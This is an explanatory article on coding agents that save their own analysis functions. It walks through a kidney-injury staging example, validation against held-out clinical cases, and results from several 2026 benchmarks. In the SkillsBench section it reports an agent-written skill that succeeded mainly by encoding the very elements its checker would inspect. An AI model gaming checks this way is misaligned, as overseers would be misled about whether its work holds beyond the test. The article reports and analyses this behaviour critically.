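# Letting AI agents write, validate and save their own analysis functions, and how to oversee it

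## What it means for an agent to save its own analysis functions

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a few lines of code, runs them, reads the output or error message, and decides what to do next. Hospitals and research groups can use such agents to analyse data. For example, someone might ask in plain words how many intensive-care patients developed a kidney injury last year. The agent then searches the database, writes a query, fixes it if it fails, and reports a number.

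Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*, note that coding agents typically discard every parser, schema check and join script after answering a question, then redo the work for the next one. An agent can instead name a piece of its code and store it, so that later analyses can call it rather than write it again. The stored piece is a *saved function*. Code written for one question and then discarded is *fresh code*. A *library* is the collection of saved functions, together with the descriptions an agent uses to find and choose them.

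### Code that outlives its question

The most obvious reason for an agent to save code is to avoid repeating work. Yang and colleagues describe an analyst who asks which metropolitan area accounts for the largest share of its state's fraud reports. The data are in 52 files, one per state or territory, which have irregular headers and are stored among thousands of others. An agent that opens and cleans them one at a time reaches its 30-step limit before it can answer, and it has to start over for the next question about the same files. With a saved function that loads all 52, the agent can replace this procedure with a single call.

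Saving a function also means that any mistake in it is repeated each time the agent uses it. Suppose an agent answers fifty questions about kidney injury, writing new code for each, and picks an unsuitable starting value in five of them. Those five answers are wrong, but a reader might notice by comparing them with the other 45. If the same choice is in a saved function, all fifty answers are wrong in the same direction, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), warns that errors compound once an agent stores and reuses an unreliable tool.

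But the same permanence makes oversight possible. A saved function stays as it is, so a person can read it, test it on cases with known answers before the agent uses it again, and expect the same input to give the same output later.

The tests have to catch *silent errors*, which are wrong but plausible results from code that runs without an error message. Unlike a crash, a silent error does not prompt a repair. Yang and colleagues give some typical examples: a function reads a table at the wrong level of detail, drops rows while parsing, or joins two tables on keys that do not match.

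### Functions, instructions and tables

An agent can store other things besides functions, and they fail differently. A saved function for kidney injury takes a patient's identifier and returns a stage; the computer carries out the same steps at every call. A *skill* is a stored package of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts. It might tell the agent to prefer creatinine values from before the admission, and to report "unknown" when there are none. The agent reads this text afresh each time and may follow it well or badly. (Some writers use the word more widely. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count any reusable procedure as a skill if it has a condition for when to apply it, a rule for when to stop and an interface for calling it, whether it consists of prose, code or both.)

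The remaining kind is a precomputed index or table, such as a list of every patient's usual creatinine that the agent computes one night and consults afterwards. Looking up a value is fast, but the list goes out of date as soon as new laboratory results arrive, even if the code that built it was correct.

In practice, libraries often mix code, data and instructions. One tool in Yang and colleagues' library searches a 93-megabyte catalogue of the available data, which took about four minutes to build, and a separate file contains instructions on when to use each tool. On one benchmark, the agent scored 63.2% without a library, 68.7% with the tools alone, and 72.5% with both tools and instructions. But instructions can also hurt performance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents did worse with skills they had written for themselves than with no skills.

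### A function that stages kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors detect it mainly through creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing. The most common criteria come from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), which publishes guidelines on kidney disease. According to the reference article *Acute Kidney Injury*, one criterion is a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL or more within 48 hours. Another compares creatinine with the patient's normal level, called the *baseline*. A level 1.5 times the baseline means stage 1, twice the baseline means stage 2 and three times means stage 3. Applying these criteria is a task well suited to a saved function, and *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one called `kdigo_stages` among the functions its agent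 can call.

A first draft might look like this:

```
function stage_kidney_injury(patient):
    values   = all creatinine results for patient, in mg/dL
    baseline = choose_baseline(values)         # which value?
    if baseline is missing: return 0           # or "unknown"?
    peak = highest value during this admission
    rise = largest increase between two values
           at most 48 hours apart
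    if peak / baseline >= 3.0 or peak >= 4.0:  return 3
    if peak / baseline >= 2.0:                 return 2
    if peak / baseline >= 1.5 or rise >= 0.3:  return 1   # >= or > ?
    return 0
```

Nearly every line of the function contains a choice, although it looks like a plain transcription of the guideline. For example, a patient might have a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL seven months before admission, 0.7 two months before, 1.1 on arrival and 1.4 forty hours later.

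| Baseline rule | Baseline | Peak ÷ baseline | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent value before admission | 0.7 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Mean of values from the year before admission | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1 |
| First value in hospital | 1.1 | 1.27 | 1 if the rule is "at least 0.3", none if "more than 0.3" |

Published research uses all of these baselines, and the choice affects how many patients count as having a kidney injury. *Relevance of New Definitions to Incidence and Prognosis of Acute Kidney Injury* applied several of them to the same 4,733 hospital patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. 23% had a kidney injury when the baseline was the first creatinine measured in hospital, compared with 44% when it was the lowest value from the previous three months. The number in stage 3 rose from 346 to 658.

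The comparison sign is just as easy to get wrong, because published papers differ on it. *Development of mortality prediction model in the elderly hospitalized AKI patients* cites the KDIGO criteria and gives the threshold as "more than" 0.3 mg/dL. *Machine learning for the prediction of acute kidney injury* describes a creatinine rise "beyond 0.3 mg/dL" and, in brackets in the same sentence, a rise of at least the equivalent amount in other units. An agent that learns the rule from such papers could pick up either version. Even a function with the right sign can give the wrong result, because Python stores most decimal numbers as binary approximations and computes 1.4 − 1.1 as 0.2999999999999998. With the arrival value as baseline, a function that correctly tests for "at least 0.3" would therefore return "no injury" for the patient in the table, without raising an error.

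Some patients have no earlier measurement to use as a baseline. In *COVID-19-related acute kidney injury*, a British cohort study, the researchers used the most recent value from 8 to 365 days before admission when there was one. If not, and the patient had no record of chronic kidney disease, they took the lowest value during the stay, provided it was in the normal range. Otherwise, they used a standard equation to back-calculate a baseline from an assumed level of kidney function. *The definition and detection of acute kidney injury* tested such back-calculation in intensive-care patients and found it no better than drawing baselines at random from a plausible distribution.

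The draft above is worse because it returns 0 for patients with no baseline, which makes "no data" indistinguishable from "no injury". If 300 of 1,000 patients have no baseline and 210 of the other 700 have an injury, the rate among patients with data is 30%, but the function gives 21%.

The line for stage 3 is also easy to get wrong. The British study assigns stage 3 once creatinine reaches 4.0 mg/dL, whereas the machine-learning study requires an *increase* of 4.0. A patient whose creatinine rises from 3.6 to 4.1 is therefore in stage 3 by the first definition and stage 1 by the second. The draft also tests for 4.0 without first checking whether creatinine has changed, so it classifies a patient with chronic kidney disease whose creatinine has been 4.2 for a year as a severe acute case.

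### Which cases the agent may see

To find such faults, someone needs cases with known answers. Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 past patients, and two kidney specialists have read each record and agreed on a stage. The hospital scores the function's output against these stages, which are called the *reference answers*. It gives the agent 100 of the records as *development data*, which the agent may look at and get feedback on while it writes and repairs the function. The other 900 are *held-out data*, which must have no influence on how anyone writes, repairs or chooses the function.

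The first draft matches the specialists on 82 of the 100 development patients. The agent studies the 18 failures, changes the baseline rule, fixes the rounding and reaches 97. That 97% overstates how well the function works, because the agent fitted the function to those patients. The function might match the specialists on 810 of the 900 held-out patients when run on them once, and this 90% is a better estimate for new patients of the same kind. If the agent then studies the 90 failures and changes the function again, the 900 become development data too, and an unbiased score requires new cases.

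Reference answers can be wrong, so a high score shows only that a function agrees with them. For example, if the answers came from an old database script that takes the first hospital value as the baseline, a function that does the same would score perfectly, while a clinically better one would lose marks.

The *acceptance test* is the check a function must pass before it enters the library, for instance a minimum score on the held-out patients. Passing is only weak evidence that the function will work on patients unlike those in the test. A function that did well on adults in one hospital's intensive-care unit may fail on children, or on data that give creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, which makes the number for the same level about 88 times as large. A *scope statement* therefore records the population, data source, units and purpose for which the function was tested. A *provenance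 record* logs who or what wrote the function, from which sources and with which tests, and which results have used it.

Definitions also change. KDIGO (2026) released a draft of its first major update to the kidney-injury guideline since 2012 for public review until May 11, 2026. The draft wording on KDIGO's feedback form defines acute kidney injury as one or more abnormalities of kidney function *or structure*, arising within up to seven days, "in the appropriate clinical context". A function cannot determine the clinical context from creatinine values alone. If a definition like this takes effect, every function that encodes the 2012 rule will need *revalidation*, which means testing it again because the data, definition, software or use has changed.

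### How earlier systems decided what to keep

Since at least 2023, researchers have been building agents that write their own tools. These systems differ most in what a tool must do to be saved.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then a leading model, write a Python function from three solved problems and check it on three more. A cheaper model then applied the function to 240 new problems. On a meeting-scheduling task, the cheaper model's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100%. But six examples are too few to test a function thoroughly. When a check failed, the system rewrote only the call to the function, not the function itself, and in 60 trials error messages led the model to correct its mistake only twice. When the cheaper model wrote the functions, it failed every attempt on the harder tasks, mostly because its code was too specific and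 might work only on the examples it came from.

In the same month, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft and build up a library of small programs, such as one for crafting a stone shovel. A program was saved if a second copy of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game that the task was complete. This works because the game state shows the result, such as a shovel in the inventory. A hospital database offers no comparable evidence, since no record in it changes when a function returns the wrong stage.

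*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) relied on agreement between solutions instead of labels or an environment. For each question, it sampled 15 candidate solutions from the model, discarded those that crashed, and kept the most common answer. If the chosen solution included a new function, the system added that function to its library. It also periodically deleted functions it had rarely used. Agreement is good evidence when the candidates make different mistakes, but if all 15 take the arrival value as the baseline, they will agree on the wrong stage.

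*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber et al., 2025) describes a more ambitious system, ToolMaker, which turns the published code behind research papers, most of them medical, into functions an agent can call. ToolMaker ran each new tool on one example, without the correct output to compare against, and kept the tool if its language model rated the output plausible and detected no sign of an error. Twelve of the 15 tools passed all their held-out tests. One of the other three, a tool for protein structures, failed on a sequence with a masked position, which its single example had lacked. When Wölflein and colleagues added a masked position to the example and reran ToolMaker, the new tool passed.

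Agents in 2026 vary widely in how strictly they test a function before saving it. Ossowski and colleagues score functions against labelled patient cases, while some other systems keep any tool that runs without an error. Yang and colleagues have the agent repeat its questions with the new tool. They keep the tool if the agent uses it, finishes without many extra steps, and gives no answer that the evidence supports less well than the old one. They also explain why running without an error was once a reasonable test. Many earlier agents built a tool because they were stuck without it, such as a program to download a transcript, so a tool that did the job had more or less been shown to work. An agent analysing data is seldom stuck, because it can always write new code, and a wrong function can still run and return a number.

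A hospital or research group that works with coding agents must decide whether to let an agent save functions for a given job with the data at hand. If it does, it must also decide how to oversee the work: who tests each function, on which patients and against whose answers, who reads the code, and what has to happen before someone uses a function for a purpose its tests did not cover.

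## From a clinical guideline to a saved function, step by step

Hospitals that want an agent to answer questions about patients usually have experts write its functions by hand. This is slow, and the functions cover only what the experts thought of. Ossowski and colleagues built CodeClinic to test whether a coding agent can write them from clinical guidelines and about a hundred labelled cases for each function. They call the method *autoformalization*, a term from mathematics for translating an informal statement into a form a computer can process.

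### The records and the answer key

The patient records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to PhysioNet, which distributes it, the database covers people admitted to intensive care or the emergency department between 2008 and 2022, and its makers deliberately did not clean the data. An agent that needs creatinine values must therefore find the numeric code for creatinine and handle any errors in the hospital's records. The database also changes between versions. One release removed 15,748 patients and 3,762 intensive-care stays, according to MIT's changelog, so a function's score applies only to the version it was measured on.

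The public MIMIC Code Repository contains code that researchers wrote to compute common clinical quantities from the raw records. The code is in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and its results are called *derived tables*. One lists each patient's kidney-injury stage over time. CodeClinic covers 63 clinical concepts, each corresponding to one derived table, and takes its reference answers from these tables. A typical question is how many hours after admission a patient first started continuous dialysis. The agents are supposed to use only the raw tables, so they have to reproduce what the human-written SQL computes.

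Some derived tables build on others. The sepsis table, for example, needs an organ failure score and a table of suspected infections, which in turn need laboratory results, drug records and more. Ossowski and colleagues sort the concepts by the length of their longest chain of dependencies. There are 34 concepts at level 1 (such as vital signs), 17 at level 2 (such as baseline creatinine) and 12 at level 3 or deeper.

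They sampled up to 1,000 intensive-care stays for each concept, which gave 63,000 questions. The agent may use 6,300 of them, or about 100 per concept, while it builds the library. The other 56,700 are reserved for the final test. They kept the first group small because labelled cases are scarce and expensive in a real hospital.

### From search to submission

Before the agent starts, a language model searches PubMed, an index of medical papers, for guidelines and reviews on each concept. It takes the top three to five and summarizes what it can read of them as a definition with thresholds, severity stages, time windows and a list of the measurements needed.

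The agent then works on one concept at a time. It runs on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with 27 billion parameters. In outline, the algorithm is:

```
best_function = none
best_score    = 0
repeat up to 100 times:
    the agent writes code; the system runs it and shows the output
    if the agent has not submitted a function yet: next round
    score = share of development questions that a second agent
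            answers correctly with the help of the function
    if score > best_score: remember this function and its score
    if score >= 0.90: stop
    show the agent its score and the questions that went wrong
return best_function
```

For kidney staging, the agent would first search the guideline summaries and read the one on acute kidney injury. It would then search the library. Because the system builds concepts in order of dependency, a function that collects a patient's creatinine values may already exist, and the agent can read its description and load it. Next, the agent lists the database tables and looks up the codes it needs, which Ossowski and colleagues forbid it to guess. Finally, it writes the staging function, tries it on a few patients, checks that the results look reasonable and submits it.

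A silent error produces results that look reasonable, so validation has to rely mainly on the labelled questions. The agent may choose any output format, such as a number, a table or text, so the system can't compare the function's output directly with the reference answers. Instead, a second agent reads each question, calls the function and works out an answer from the output.

If the score is below 90%, the agent receives it with a trace of the failures and revises the function. If the score is above 90%, the system saves the function. The paper is inconsistent about a score of exactly 90%. Its description of the method requires accuracy to exceed 90%, but the printed algorithm accepts 90% itself. The same slip between "more than" and "at least" affects the 0.3 mg/dL threshold.

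The limit of 100 rounds includes those the agent spends exploring the database. When the record of a session passes 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a language model replaces it with a summary of the database facts, the latest code and the test results so far, and the agent loses anything else it had learned.

### What the library changed

For the main comparison, a much smaller model with four billion parameters answered the 56,700 held-out questions under three conditions. In the first, it wrote fresh code with only the raw tables and a tool for querying them. In the second, it could also call the functions saved in the library. In the third, Ossowski and colleagues *fine-tuned* the model, training it further by rewarding correct answers to 50 example questions per concept.

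| | Fresh code | Fine-tuning | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (34 concepts) | 44.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| Level 2 (17 concepts) | 32.8% | 36.5% | 41.5% |
| Level 3 or deeper (12 concepts) | 26.3% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| Overall, as published | 38.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| Overall, weighted by number of concepts | 38.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Tokens per question | 30,479 | 22,376 | 23,569 |

The published overall figure for fine-tuning is the plain average of the three levels, while the other two figures give each concept equal weight, so it is not comparable with them. Calculated their way, fine-tuning scores 46.0%, slightly more than the library. The library still has a clear advantage on concepts that depend on other concepts, where fine-tuning adds little to fresh code. It also had about twice as many examples per concept to learn from.

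Oversight is another reason to prefer the library to a fine-tuned model, even if the two are equally accurate. A clinician can read a saved function and object to its choice of baseline, but can't do that with a model's weights.

How much the library improves on fresh code is less certain than the table suggests. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote the functions and the four-billion-parameter model wrote the fresh code, so part of the gain may come from using a larger model to write the code. The baseline is also uncertain, because in another comparison in the same paper, a four-billion-parameter model scores 21.0% with fresh code on these questions, not 38.1%. The paper names the small model as Qwen3-4B in one place and Qwen3.5-4B in another, and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which score is right, the library added 7 percentage points or 24. The library does seem to help,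 since accuracy rose for every model that Ossowski and colleagues tried with it. But a stronger model can matter more than a library. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.1% with fresh code alone, although its accuracy also fell from 58.4% at level 1 to 41.1% at level 3 and deeper.

The small model used 23% fewer tokens per question with the library, but building the library took about 20 hours per concept on one graphics processor (GPU), or around 1,260 GPU-hours for all 63 concepts. The 27-billion-parameter model took 114 GPU-hours to answer all 56,700 test questions with fresh code. Building the library therefore took about eleven times as much computing as the entire test without it, so the library could save computing overall only if it were heavily reused.

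Ossowski and colleagues also tried the functions on a task closer to bedside work. An agent follows a patient through the first 48 hours of intensive care. Every four hours, it decides whether to continue monitoring or escalate care, and names the conditions it suspects. Some conditions, such as sepsis, stay active once they appear, while others, such as being on a ventilator, end when the treatment does. The test covers 2,000 stays with 13 decisions each.

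With fresh code, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right action in 76.2% of decisions and got all 13 right in 34.0% of stays. But the right action was "escalate" in 20,114 of the 26,000 decisions, so a program that always escalated, without looking at the patient, would score 77.4%. The comparison is approximate because the largest models ran on a 21% sample of the data. Most models chose the right action more often with the library than without it, but since a constant answer does as well as the best model, a gain of a few points on this measure is weak evidence that the functions helped anyone monitor a patient. The lists of suspected conditions are more informative. On these, the best model scored 43.9 out of 100 with fresh code, on a measure that penalises both missed and false conditions.

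### Why 90% shrank to 45%

The acceptance test requires 90% accuracy, but an agent with the library answered only 45.3% of the held-out questions correctly. Ossowski and colleagues don't report enough to explain the gap, but their description suggests several causes.

Some functions may never have reached 90%. As printed, the algorithm returns the best candidate after the last round regardless of its score, so a function that peaked at 55% could still be saved to the library. The paper does not report how many functions reached 90%.

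For those that did pass, 90% is too high an estimate, because the agent also gets feedback on the development questions used to decide acceptance. The system also stops at the first score of 90% or more, possibly after dozens of attempts. A submitted function stays in the agent's session, so according to the printed algorithm, the system scores it again after every later round in which the agent runs code. If the second agent's answers vary slightly between scorings, a function that would average 87% has several chances to reach 90% by luck.

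The score depends on the second agent as well as the function, because that agent can also query the database and may find the right answer when the function returns a wrong one. Its printed instructions list the derived tables as available, although the authors describe a set-up with raw tables only. If the derived tables were available during scoring, the agent could have looked up the answers in them.

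In the final test, a weaker model has to use the functions. It must find a suitable one, load it, call it with the right identifier, and extract the right number from the output, whatever format the larger model gave it.

As a rough calculation, suppose the functions were right 90% of the time, and whenever the small model did not use one properly, it wrote fresh code with its usual accuracy of 38.1%. It would reach 45.3% by using the library properly for only 14% of the questions. So either the model made very little use of the functions, or many of them were much less accurate than 90%. A hospital would need to know which, because low use calls for better descriptions and low accuracy calls for better functions. Running each function on held-out cases with no agent in between would test this directly, but that requires a fixed output format, and CodeClinic's agent was free to choose its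 own.

### Agreement with whose code?

Ossowski and colleagues call the functions in their library "verified". Because the reference answers come from the derived tables, "verified" means that the functions agree with the SQL other people wrote to build those tables, including its mistakes.

The SQL for kidney staging has an error. A creatinine of 4.0 mg/dL or more should count as stage 3 only if it has also risen by at least 0.3 within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline. Unlike the first draft in the earlier example, the SQL does check for a rise. But it checks for the 0.3 rise by testing whether the lowest value of the past 48 hours was 3.7 or less, which is correct only when the current value is exactly 4.0. Suppose a patient's creatinine is now 5.0 and the lowest value over the past week was 3.8, measured yesterday. It has risen by 1.2, four times the required amount, but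 the SQL assigns a lower stage because 3.8 is more than 3.7 and 5.0 is less than 1.5 × 3.8 = 5.7.

Chessing234 (2026), a contributor to the repository, proposed a correction in May, *Fix KDIGO AKI Stage 3 SCr criterion to use a +0.3 increase*, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author. According to Chessing234, a maintainer had already confirmed the change, but GitHub, which hosts the code, lists the proposal as closed but not merged. If CodeClinic's tables come from the uncorrected SQL, a function that stages this patient correctly loses a mark, and the feedback pushes the agent towards the mistake.

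Clinicians have found similar problems in other derived tables. In *M4Bench*, Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 28 tasks of rebuilding such tables, 26 of them on MIMIC-IV, and had two clinicians review each task. They work at the MIT laboratory behind the MIMIC Code Repository, so they know the reference code well. Most of the tables appear in two tasks, an easier one that supplies some intermediate tables and a harder one that starts from the raw records. The reviewers noted that the reference code's rule for suspected infection counts so many kinds of laboratory culture that it can find infections where there are none, and these errors carry over into the sepsis table. The organ-failure score treats a missing measurement as 0, the score for a healthy organ. The draft kidney function made the same mistake when it returned 0 for patients without a baseline. Another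 table omits angiotensin II, a drug that raises blood pressure. The team kept these faults in the answer key to avoid redefining the test and repeating the experiments, and they state that their scores measure agreement with public code, "not clinical correctness".

Some derived tables are unsuitable for bedside use even when they are correct. As Ill and colleagues point out, the baseline creatinine table identifies patients with chronic kidney disease from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. A function that reproduced the table perfectly would work in a study of past patients, but not on a patient's second day in hospital, when those codes don't exist yet.

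Their results also show that an average can hide many failed runs. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, matched 70% of the reference values on average, and 84% when they had a skill written for the task. But only 13 of 280 runs without a skill passed every check, and only 25 of 280 with one. Most of the failed runs produced the right rows but put wrong values in some of them.

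Kidney staging was one of the tasks where skills made no difference. The agents matched at least 94% of the reference values without help when they could use ready-made intermediate tables, but when they had to start from the raw records, as in CodeClinic, they made errors that the skill did not fix. The staging rule seems to be the easy part, so a reviewer of such a function should check most carefully how it collects and prepares the measurements.

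### Rules that differ between hospitals

Ossowski and colleagues point out that clinical definitions vary between institutions, so a question about sepsis or kidney injury often has no single right answer. This is a good argument for training an agent on local answers, even flawed ones, because labelled cases from a hospital's own system show the agent which definition that hospital uses. The method works if the labels reflect what the hospital's clinicians want, but in the experiment the labels reflected a convention among researchers who use MIMIC-IV. Ossowski and colleagues also did not try the method at a second hospital.

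The earlier table showed three baseline rules for kidney injury, and there are others. The MIMIC-IV reference code uses the lowest creatinine of the past seven days as the baseline. *Patient outcomes following AKI and AKD*, a population-based cohort study, uses the median of the values from 8 to 365 days before or the lowest value from the last 1 to 7 days, whichever is lower. The patient in the earlier table had values of 0.9 and 0.7 mg/dL in the year before admission and 1.1 on arrival, so the baseline is 1.1 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second. If creatinine then rises to 1.6 within 40 hours, the ratio to baseline is 1.45 under the first rule, and the patient is in stage 1 only because creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dL. Under the second rule the ratio is 2.0, which puts the patient in stage 2.

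American hospitals may need another version for reporting. The *eCQM QICore Content Implementation Guide* from HL7, a health data standards organisation, includes a quality measure that checks for a rise of at least 0.3 from the lowest creatinine within 24 hours. If that yields no result, it uses the first value within 48 hours. It excludes obstetric patients. A library could reasonably contain all three functions if their descriptions make clear which is which.

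Definitions can also differ in what they measure. KDIGO stages kidney injury by urine output as well as creatinine, and in some patients the urine criterion matters more than the choice of baseline. *Algorithm-based detection of acute kidney injury according to full KDIGO criteria* reports that in 75% of 13,755 cases of kidney injury after heart surgery, a drop in urine output alone determined the patient's highest stage, compared with 13% for creatinine alone. A function that uses only creatinine, like the one in the running example, would give most of these patients too low a stage or miss their injury.

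An agent can't learn such local choices from a summary of published papers. A language model wrote CodeClinic's summaries, mostly from abstracts and whatever full text was available. The team checked them by hand, but the authors acknowledge that the summaries may still deviate from the original guidelines. The agent has to infer anything the summary leaves out by seeing which of its hundred or so answers were wrong.

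On eight of their tasks, Ill and colleagues instead gave the agents a complete description of the clinical rule in ordinary language, without any database codes. The average match with the reference rose from 61% to 77%. For baseline creatinine, it rose from 62% to 79%, and a full skill, which also explained where to find the data, added less than one point. On this task, the agents had mainly lacked the definition. For mechanical ventilation, however, the written rule did not help at all, while the skill raised the match from 54% to 78%.

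They recommend deciding, before anyone writes code, what one row of the output represents, when each time window begins and ends, which units apply, how to handle missing values and ties, and which database codes supply each measurement. CodeClinic leaves most of these decisions to the agent. A hospital that adopts its method could have a clinician make them first, then use the labelled cases to check whether the function follows them.

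Results at another hospital may well be worse than on MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-IV's layout and reference SQL have been public for years, and models have probably seen both in training. When Ill and colleagues disguised the names of tables and columns, GPT-5.4 Mini's average match without skills fell from 64% to 56%. Unfamiliar names make the work harder for anyone, so the drop doesn't show how much the model had memorised, but a hospital's private database will be unfamiliar too.

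Ossowski and colleagues warn that errors in the functions could pass unnoticed into the systems that support clinical decisions. They add that about 100 cases per concept may be too few to reveal rare problems, and that functions developed on patients from one Boston hospital may be less reliable for groups underrepresented there. They advise validating any such library at each institution before clinical use. For MIMIC-IV, 63 tables of ready-made answers already existed. A hospital without such tables would have to pay clinicians to label its cases for each concept.

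## Deciding whether an agent should build functions for a given job

A hospital that follows CodeClinic's method pays for labelled cases, computing time and code review before its agent answers any questions. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the job.

The best reason to have an agent build functions is consistency. Suppose the hospital reports each month the share of its patients who had a kidney injury, and an agent writes new code for each report. If in March the agent uses the first hospital value as the baseline, and in April it uses the lowest value from the previous three months, the rate can nearly double, as in the cirrhosis cohort described earlier, even though the patients are no sicker. A saved function returns the same stage for the same patient every time, which Ossowski and colleagues call critical for reproducibility in clinical settings.

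A saved function can also apply the hospital's own definition. A clinician needs to read it only once, instead of reading fifty new scripts for fifty questions. The agent can reuse it without exploring the database again for each question, and the hospital doesn't have to wait for an expert to write the code.

Saving a function also has drawbacks. A mistake in it persists, and people may trust the function more because it is in a library. Someone has to maintain the code, and the agent may never call it. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill verified in several contexts is more reliable than a plan the agent improvises, just as a tested library function is more reliable than inline code. This is a good reason to trust tested functions, but not code that an agent has saved without testing.

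### What happens when agents save without a test

The main experiment on saving skills without testing them is *SkillsBench*, which has 87 tasks in fields from hydrology to finance and a program that checks each result. Three agent set-ups tried the tasks without skills, with skills people had prepared, and with skills they wrote themselves. To write its own skills, an agent studied the task but was told not to solve it. It then attempted the task with those skills in a new session, without access to its earlier reasoning.

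| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-prepared skills raised the agents' scores by 18 to 25 percentage points, while the skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8 to 12. A few trials with self-written skills are missing, but the drop would still be about 7 to 10 points if all of them had succeeded. Claude Code did worse with its own skills than without any, although it ran at a higher effort setting when using them.

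To find out why, the team audited twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, most of them from tasks where the results differed sharply between conditions. In ten of the runs, the agent did not list, read or mention its skills, so the skills could not have affected the result.

In another case, writing the skill got in the way of the task. Claude Code had already produced a correct 3D file while exploring, but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before Claude Code finished writing the skill, and it never submitted the file.

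When an agent did use its skills, they could contain errors stated as fact. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The agent's skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that converted them, which put the mass off by a factor of 1,000. Two runs used the script without questioning it and failed, although every other step was correct. The human-prepared skill included a warning against this conversion. The example is not clear-cut, because the team later changed its checker to accept the millimetre reading too, but it shows how an assumption can go unchecked once it is in a skill.

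The clearest success for a self-written skill came from one that contained the answers to its own test. The task was to stop a web page's layout from shifting. Claude Code had written the skill in the same environment where the checker later ran. The skill listed that page's faulty components and every element the checker would inspect, so it would have been little help with any other page.

These results don't settle whether agents should save functions. Twelve runs, mostly chosen for extreme differences, show what can go wrong but not how often. Acceptance testing and reuse across different questions are the main reasons to expect a benefit from saving, but nobody tested the self-written skills before the agents used them, and each skill served only the task it was written for. The size of the loss from self-written skills is also uncertain, since Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier version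 of the benchmark in which it was only 1.3 points. The gain from human-prepared skills is probably larger than most users would see, because the team rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

A separate benchmark found little effect in either direction. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write skills from code repositories and long documents, using five different methods. Another model then attempted 187 tasks with and without these skills. Without them, it solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With them, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. The margin of error on individual results was about five points, so most of these differences could be chance.

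In their comparison on the repository tasks, skills written before the agent knew the task generally did worse than skills written for a known task. A hospital library meant for future questions has the same disadvantage. When the source was a document of specialist knowledge, 44% of the failures they analysed came from misapplied rules or conditions and 37% from wrong numbers or formulas. A function that encodes a clinical guideline could easily go wrong in the same ways.

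However, Zhou and colleagues included a task in the benchmark only if a reference skill could solve it, and they had refined each reference skill using feedback from test cases. The methods they compared never saw those tests. The source material was therefore sufficient, and the agents may have needed that feedback, although a skill repaired against a set of tests will naturally do well on them.

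The human-prepared skills in *SkillsBench* were useful because they supplied knowledge that the agents did not apply on their own. On a flood-risk task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the probability distribution used by the US Geological Survey, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. An agent that writes down only what it already believes doesn't gain this knowledge, so it needs a written definition, labelled cases or some other outside source to correct it.

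### Agent-written functions that beat the experts'

*Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* (2026) used three existing tools: Polaris, which detects spots in images of cells; Cellpose, which outlines cells; and MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, in this case close-up images of skin. The models in these tools stayed fixed, and the agents wrote the code that prepares an image for the model and the code that cleans up the model's output.

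In each round, an agent proposed three pairs of functions. The system scored them on labelled images and stored them with their scores, so the next round could build on earlier attempts. A further step could automatically tune numerical settings such as thresholds. For the final comparison with the experts' code, the researchers used separate test images: 94 for Polaris, 807 for Cellpose and only 25 for MedSAM.

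The experts had put a lot of work into their versions. Cellpose's preparation code has a development history of more than three years and nine adjustable settings. The agents' functions still did better, and some are now part of an official codebase.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they optimised their code for one dataset, whereas the experts wrote theirs for users with many kinds of images. But a hospital wants code tailored this way when it asks for a function that follows its own definition of kidney injury.

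Unlike the skill-writing agents, the imaging agents received a score for every candidate. A factor-of-1,000 error in a measurement would probably have ruined the score, and the agent could then have tried something else. The functions also had to follow a fixed input and output format, so the system could score them without a second agent to interpret the results. CodeClinic falls between the two. It had labelled cases but no fixed format, and it showed a modest gain on held-out questions.

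### Whether agents call the functions they have

Even a correct function is useless if the agent ignores it. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 15 general-purpose programming libraries, such as one for reading command-line options. Three less capable agents then solved 242 programming problems with these libraries, with established human-written ones, and with no library.

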